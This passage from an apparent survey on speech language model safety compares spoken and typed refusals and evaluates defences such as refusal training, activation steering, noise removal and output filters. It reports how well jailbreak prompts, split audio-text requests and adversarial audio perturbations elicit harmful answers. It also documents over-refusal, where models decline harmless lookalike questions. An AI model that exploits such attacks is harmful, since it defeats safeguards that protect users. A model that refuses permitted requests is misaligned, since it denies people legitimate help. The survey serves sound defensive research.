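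These results explain successful transfer better than failed transfer. Foo and Lee excluded LLaMA-Omni because it refused almost none of the spoken requests, which left too few refusals to study. Many of its harmless answers in the test by Peng and colleagues were therefore probably not refusals. A useful next test would fit a direction on LLaMA-Omni's refusals of typed requests and measure how far spoken requests move the model along it. If they hardly move it, speech is not triggering a refusal mechanism that still works for text. The existing experiments are also limited to synthetic speech.

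### Closer ties to text can carry over its weaknesses

If speech and text trigger the same refusals, a prompt that defeats those refusals in text may also work when someone reads it aloud. Chen and colleagues call this the alignment curse. "Alignment" here means that text and speech with the same content produce similar internal representations. Let δ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of representations, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For any kind of answer U, such as a harmful one, they prove that:

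|P(U given speech) − P(U given text)| ≤ √(δ/2)

When δ is zero, as in a cascade with a perfect transcript, the model gives each kind of answer equally often in speech and text. The inequality allows any difference once δ reaches 2. It applies to both refusals and failures, so close representations also limit the safety transfer gap. In practice the limit is loose. Guaranteeing a gap of at most two points would require a δ of 0.0008, and the smallest δ in the February version of the study, 0.02, allows a gap of up to 10 points.

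Chen and colleagues tested five recent models, including Qwen3-Omni and GPT-4o's audio version, on two sets of 100 harmful requests. They scored the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 1. On the first set, answers to plain requests averaged 0.04 in text and 0.05 in speech. The share of answers without a standard refusal phrase rose from 10% in text to 26% in speech, but most of the additional answers can't have been very harmful, because the average score barely changed.

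Prompts written to trick text models were far more effective. Three methods of producing them averaged between 0.71 and 0.87 in text, and between 0.45 and 0.72 when a synthesiser read the prompts aloud. The best attacks designed for audio averaged 0.62. A developer who tests only audio attacks could therefore miss some of a speech model's most serious weaknesses.

The differences between models and methods broadly fit the theory. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni, the method with an estimated δ of 0.02 scored 0.84 in both text and speech. Another method, with a δ of 3.33, scored 0.62 in text but 0.36 in speech. Chen and colleagues suggest that the second method's prompts lost some of their meaning in speech synthesis because they relied on written formatting. In InteractiveOmni, δ was above 3 for all three methods, and their scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.94 in text but only from 0.21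 to 0.35 in speech.

This is a correlation across a small number of models and methods, and the models differ in other ways besides δ. Chen and colleagues present closeness as a sufficient condition for transfer, not as its only cause. Keeping speech far from text would be a weak defence in any case, because attacks designed for audio still scored as high as 0.69 on InteractiveOmni.

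## What closes the gap?

For plain spoken requests, extra training has closed most of the gap in the few models where researchers have tried it, and a good filter on the answers blocks nearly all harmful output. Adversarial audio is much harder to stop. Most remedies also have a drawback, usually that the model declines more harmless requests or gives less useful answers.

### Teaching refusal with spoken examples

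The most direct remedy is to train a model on spoken requests that it should refuse. Peri and colleagues did this in May 2024, but their two backbones, Flan-T5-XL and Mistral-7B, had almost no refusal training and gave safe answers to only 2.2% and 3.9% of the harmful questions in text. Because the models had so few text refusals to carry over or restore, the study shows only whether speech can teach refusal.

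The researchers froze the audio encoder and the backbone and trained small added layers on 160,000 pairs of synthesised spoken instructions and written answers. Some pairs taught refusal. The rest were general instructions, which they included to keep the model helpful.

The five resulting models gave safe answers to between 63% and 98% of the recorded harmful questions. The Flan-T5 models did best, and about 99% of their answers were relevant, so very few were safe only because they were off topic. Mistral's results depended heavily on how well it understood speech. Training it first to transcribe speech raised its safe answers from 63.1% to 81.4%, and its helpful answers to harmless questions from 55% to 79%. When the researchers instead trained the backbones on written versions of the examples, 97.8% of Flan-T5's answers and 63.9% of Mistral's were safe in text. Spoken examples can therefore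 teach refusal about as well as written ones, or better.

The trade-off is clearest in the fifth model, which started from the version of Mistral with written refusal training. Without the general instructions, it gave safe answers to 91.9% of harmful questions but helpful answers to only 54% of harmless ones. With them, the figures were 84.2% and 81%. It still refused some harmless questions, such as a request for hidden beaches in South Florida.

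None of this training protected the models against adversarial audio. Using full access to each model, Peri and colleagues computed tiny changes to recordings that the model had handled safely. The changes had less than a millionth of the energy of the speech on average, yet they drew harmful answers in 93% to 97% of cases, compared with under 8% for random noise. Recordings altered to defeat one model were much less effective on the others, succeeding at most 19.5% of the time, so attacks are harder without access to the target model.

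As a defence, the researchers added random noise to each recording before the model processed it, to drown out the attacker's changes. This cut the attacks' success rate from over 90% to between 0% and 8%. The share of 100 harmless questions that received helpful answers fell by 7 to 12 percentage points, though the researchers describe the effect on usefulness as small. An attacker who knew about the defence still succeeded 68.2% of the time against one Flan-T5 model, but the changes had to be much louder, at about a tenth of the speech's energy. The researchers stopped each attack after 100 steps and expect that a more patient attacker could do better.

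Learning to refuse plain speech and resisting adversarial audio are therefore separate achievements.

### Separating harmful requests from harmless lookalikes

In *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing a way to close the gap. They worked on three generations of Alibaba's speech language models, including the two Qwen models that had large gaps in the group's 2024 study.

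Ordinary training on written answers to synthesised questions worked badly. It lowered Qwen-Audio's attack success rate on spoken questions from 56.7% to 24.9%, but raised Qwen2.5-Omni's from 10.0% to 34.0%. A method that trained models to recover after starting a harmful answer cut Qwen-Audio's rate to 0.3%, but the model then refused 85.5% of harmless questions.

The choice of harmless examples made a large difference. The researchers paired each of 700 harmful questions with a harmless question in nearly the same words, such as how to teach a dog to befriend cats instead of killing them. Models trained on these pairs refused fewer harmless questions than models trained on the same harmful questions with unrelated harmless ones. Without close pairs, a model may learn to refuse whenever it hears an alarming word.

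Their own method uses the same pairs but trains the model's internal representations instead of its answers:

1. They add a typed instruction to refuse to each harmful question and record the representation from which the model predicts its first word. They subtract the representation of the matching harmless question and average the differences.
2. They keep only the parts of this average that make "I" a more likely first word, since refusals by these models usually begin with "I'm sorry". The result is a safety vector, s.
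3. They train the model so that its representation v of a harmful question moves to v + s, and that of a harmless question to v − s. A penalty on large weight changes helps to preserve other abilities.

In the table, the spoken questions came with a typed instruction, as in the 2024 study:

| Model | Spoken, before and after | Typed, before and after | Gap, before and after | Harmless questions refused |
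|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 56.7% → 7.5% | 19.5% → 0.5% | 37.2 → 7.1 points | 1.1% → 2.5% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 28.1% → 5.9% | 10.9% → 2.8% | 17.2 → 3.1 points | 1.3% → 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 10.0% → 2.1% | 13.1% → 2.7% | −3.1 → −0.6 points | 1.7% → 2.2% |

This is the best evidence that training can close a large gap without much over-refusal. The two newer models lost little general usefulness. Their scores for spoken conversation barely changed, while Qwen-Audio's fell from 6.03 to 5.43 out of 10.

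The method seems to need a fair amount of data. When *SARSteer* repeated it on Qwen2-Audio with 100 samples, the attack success rate stayed at about 52% on one test and rose from 27.5% to 38.4% on another. Yang and colleagues designed the method for plain requests and warn that adversarial audio may still get through.

### Safety training without recordings

More training on text would be a convenient fix, because developers already have large collections of written refusals. Lu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SEA*, tested this on Qwen2-Audio against a method that imitates audio without recording or synthesising any.

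SEA starts from a written harmful request and replaces the harmful phrase with "this activity". It then takes the vectors the audio encoder produces for a silent recording and adjusts them until the model describes the harmful activity when asked what activity the audio contains. The model stays frozen during this step, which takes about 12 seconds per example. The adjusted vectors, the edited request and the original refusal form one training example.

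Lu and colleagues tested typed requests, fully spoken requests, and split requests in which only the harmful phrase was spoken and the rest was typed:

| Training of Qwen2-Audio | Typed | Fully spoken | Split | Speech conversation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 7.7% | 24.1% | 5.47 |
| Written refusals | 5.1% | 4.8% | 21.4% | 5.58 |
| SEA, same training method | 3.3% | 2.2% | 1.7% | 4.87 |
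| SEA, preference training | 7.7% | 4.6% | 3.2% | 5.57 |

Refusals learned in text partly carried over to fully spoken requests, cutting the attack success rate by more than a third. But they hardly helped with split requests, where the typed words are harmless and the model has to combine them with the audio. SEA nearly eliminated harmful answers to split requests, though the test somewhat favours SEA because its training examples are split in the same way.

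Training the model to imitate the refusals lowered its conversation score. Preference training, in which the model learns to favour a refusal over a harmful answer, avoided that loss and still gave most of the benefit. Conversation scores measure general ability, so they can miss cases where the model refuses harmless requests that sound harmful.

The untrained model's results also help explain why earlier studies disagreed about Qwen2-Audio. It complied with split requests three times as often as with fully spoken ones. Yang and colleagues similarly got harmful answers in 28.1% of attempts when a typed instruction accompanied the recording and 6.2% when the model received only audio. In both studies, the model was safer with fully spoken requests than with typed ones. Its large gap therefore seems to come from splitting the request rather than from speech itself, although the wording also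 differed between conditions. This does not explain the results for Qwen-Audio, which complied with about 47% of requests in both forms when Lu and colleagues tested it.

### Steering a model towards refusal

Developers can also change a model's activations while it answers, without retraining it. *SARSteer*, from October 2025, does this by adding a fixed vector that makes refusal more likely.

The researchers first computed vectors from speech. One pointed from the average activation for harmful requests to the average for harmless ones. The other pointed from harmful requests that the model had answered to those it had refused. On spoken requests with a typed instruction, both backfired, raising Qwen2-Audio's attack success rate from 51.6% to 84.0% and 90.8%. The researchers conclude that harmful and harmless speech lie too far apart inside the model for such vectors to work.

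The harmful-to-harmless result has a simpler explanation, because that vector points in the opposite direction to the refusal direction that Foo and Lee measured. Adding it should therefore make a harmful request look harmless. The answered-to-refused vector is a fairer test of vectors from speech. It also made Kimi-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni less safe, but it reduced Voxtral's rate from 34.0% to 26.8%, a bigger improvement than SARSteer achieved on that model. Vectors from speech can therefore improve safety, but not reliably.

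SARSteer keeps the requests in speech and takes only the refusal from text:

1. It plays 100 harmful requests to the model, with and without the typed sentence "I cannot assist with that." The difference between the average activations is the refusal vector v.
2. It finds the ten directions along which the activations for 100 harmless requests vary most. If the columns of U are these directions, the part of v to remove is UUᵀv, which leaves v⊥ = v − UUᵀv.
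3. While the model answers, it adds 0.1 × v⊥ to the activations in each layer.

The second step is meant to protect harmless requests. Without it, the method blocked about as many harmful requests but refused more harmless ones.

To measure both effects together, the researchers averaged the share of harmful requests that a model refused and the share of similar-looking harmless requests that it did not refuse. A model that refuses everything scores 50% on this measure.

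| Model | Attack success, before and after | Balanced score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 51.6% → 10.8% | 70.2% → 80.0% |
| Kimi-Audio | 15.6% → 10.0% | 61.4% → 88.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 42.0% → 31.2% | 71.8% → 80.2% |
| Voxtral | 34.0% → 30.0% | 71.4% → 69.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 7.2% → 5.2% | 95.3% → 94.0% |
| MiDashengLM | 12.8% → 0.0% | 57.2% → 53.2% |

The results are impressive for Qwen2-Audio and modest for Voxtral and Qwen3-Omni. MiDashengLM has a perfect attack result, but its balanced score of 53.2% suggests that it also refuses nearly all harmless lookalikes. The scoring is also rough. An answer counts as a refusal if it contains any phrase from a list that includes "avoid", a common word in ordinary advice. In a human check of 500 answers, the judge had wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones as harmful, so some of the remaining attack success is probably false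 alarms.

Over-refusal is also a problem when steering with other kinds of input. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) found that refusal directions from text also work on images and video, but that the mismatch between text and other inputs makes models refuse safe requests. Its method corrects for the mismatch before steering. The method also assumes that the backbone already has a refusal direction, so it may do little for a backbone that never learned to refuse.

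The tests with altered recordings in *SARSteer* are poor evidence that steering resists adversarial audio. Steering reduced the attack success rate on Qwen2-Audio from 24.4% to 6.0%, but the unaltered recordings had succeeded 51.6% of the time without a defence. The alterations therefore made the attack weaker, perhaps by making the speech harder to understand.

### Undoing adversarial noise

*SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence designed specifically for altered recordings. The researchers' own alterations succeeded on average 79.5% of the time against Qwen2-Audio and 91.7% against LLaMA-Omni.

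The defence compares the model's activations for an altered recording with those for a clean version. It ranks the network's units by how much their activations change, then replaces the most affected activations with the clean values. On Qwen2-Audio, this raised the share of attacks that failed from 20.5% to as much as 99%. Replacing 5% of the activations in the backbone left the conversation score almost unchanged, at 6.80 compared with 6.77.

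Djanibekov and colleagues got those two results from different versions of the defence. They measured safety using replacement values from the original clean recording, which a real defender would not have, and usefulness using values from a recording cleaned by noise-reduction software. The safety figure is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a forecast of real performance.

Noise reduction alone made 99.2% of the attacks fail, so the main advantage of replacing activations is that it harms the model's answers less. Noise reduction lowered the conversation score to 6.28, and adding random noise, as Peri and colleagues did, lowered it to between 5.25 and 5.96. The strongest noise also raised Qwen2-Audio's word error rate on clean speech from 2.6% to 27.9%. However, SPIRIT needs about three times the computation, in addition to the noise reduction. The attacks targeted the undefended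 model, so it is unknown how well the defence would work against recordings designed to defeat it.

SPIRIT provides little evidence about the safety transfer gap. It reports that neither model it tested complied with any plain spoken request, whereas Peng and colleagues found that LLaMA-Omni complied with most of theirs. SPIRIT scores compliance by looking for answers that affirm the request, which may explain part of the disagreement.

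### Filters and safety prompts

A developer can also leave the model as it is and check its answers before the user receives them. Peng and colleagues compared two such filters with three safety prompts, which are written instructions to reject harmful requests. The table gives average attack success rates for their 12 models:

| Defence | Plain spoken requests | Plain requests and eight kinds of attack |
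|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5% | 53.7% |
| Llama Guard filter | 0.4% | 35.7% |
| Azure filter | 12.6% | 43.1% |
| JailbreakBench prompt | 11.9% | 43.7% |
| FigStep prompt | 9.2% | 40.5% |
| AdaShield prompt | 9.4% | 34.1% |

Llama Guard almost eliminated harmful answers to plain spoken requests. It checks the answer as text, so it can work even when the model fails to refuse a spoken request. This closes the gap in the finished product without changing the model. Microsoft's Azure filter was less effective, so the choice of filter matters a lot.

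Attacks remained a serious problem. The most effective one, which optimises the spoken prompt against the model's responses, still succeeded 81.0% of the time with Llama Guard and 75.9% with AdaShield. For persuasive rewordings, the rates were 82.1% and 57.2%. A defence succeeded on a request only if it stopped all 40 rewordings of it. Llama Guard more than doubled the average number of attempts that a successful attack needed.

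Filters had little effect on the models' accuracy on 455 spoken multiple-choice questions, while AdaShield, the strongest of the prompts overall, lowered it by up to 6.3%. This test understates the problem with safety prompts, because general-knowledge questions rarely sound harmful. In the *SARSteer* tests, Qwen2-Audio refused 21.6% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A version of AdaShield raised that to 36.0%, and a version of the FigStep prompt raised it to 63.6%, though the model's score on a general audio benchmark fell by only 0.04 and 0.12 points out of 10, respectively. With AdaShield, Qwen2.5-Omni, Qwen3-Omni and Voxtral each refused about 54% or 55% of these harmless requests, compared with 1% or less without it.

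OpenAI's moderation of GPT-4o checks transcripts of both the user's speech and the model's reply. When a harmful request is spoken plainly, its words appear in the transcript, so a text classifier can recognise them much as it would in a typed message. Checking transcripts might also catch some adversarial audio, if the changes that mislead the speech language model do not also corrupt the transcript.

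A filter that checks only transcripts can't detect a risk that is evident only from the speaker's voice. If a child and an adult ask the same question about using a power drill, the transcripts are identical, so the filter must treat them alike. Checking the reply doesn't help either, because the same instructions may be suitable for the adult and dangerous for the child. To tell the two cases apart, the filter would need the recording or a written description of the speaker, and that description is only as reliable as the system that infers age from the voice.
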